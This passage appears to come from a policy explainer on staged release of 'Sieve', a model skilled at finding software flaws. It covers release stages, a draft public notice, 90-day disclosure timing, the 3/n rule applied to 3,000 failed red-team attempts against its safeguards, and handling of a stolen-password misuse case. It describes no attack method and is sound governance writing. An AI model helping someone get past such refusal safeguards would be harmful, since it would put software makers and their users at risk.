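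| 150 | Everyone, through a version that blocks attacks; vetted users keep the full version | Outside testers fail to get a working attack in 3,000 varied attempts | A system card for both versions, explaining what each refuses |
| 240 | No change | 90 days pass after the public release | Technical details of fixed flaws, and a review of what went wrong |

The first notice could be short: "We are using an unreleased model that is much better than our public models at finding software flaws. An outside evaluator, whom we name below, is testing it. We will publish more and open applications for early access within 30 days."

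The dates are based on the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. If a researcher joins on day 60 and reports a flaw at once, the 90 days end on day 150, when the public gets Sieve. For a flaw reported on day 149, they end on day 239, so the company waits until day 240 to publish the details.

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 failed attempts to get past the safeguards are still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.1 per cent. At that rate, about ten of 10,000 similar attempts by criminals might succeed. The company therefore has to keep monitoring the public version and withdraw it if the safeguards prove worse than the test suggested.

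Suppose that on day 75 a thief uses a member's stolen password to attack a shipping company with Sieve. The developer should immediately suspend everyone who joined on day 60, tell the shipping company the same day, and publish a short notice once it has fixed the security flaw. It can restore access when the evaluator is satisfied with the fix. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend access this way, but OpenAI could not have done so with GPT-2 because people had downloaded the model.

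A harder problem comes on day 150, when members have reported 2,000 serious flaws and software makers have fixed 1,500 of them. The company expects another month to cut the unfixed flaws from 500 to 300. That is worth waiting for if the public version might help attackers find the remaining flaws, but not if a rival already sells an equally good model. The evaluator should be able to approve one 30-day extension, with a public explanation. If the company still doesn't want to release Sieve on day 180, it should announce that the model will stay restricted and reopen applications to everyone it turned away.
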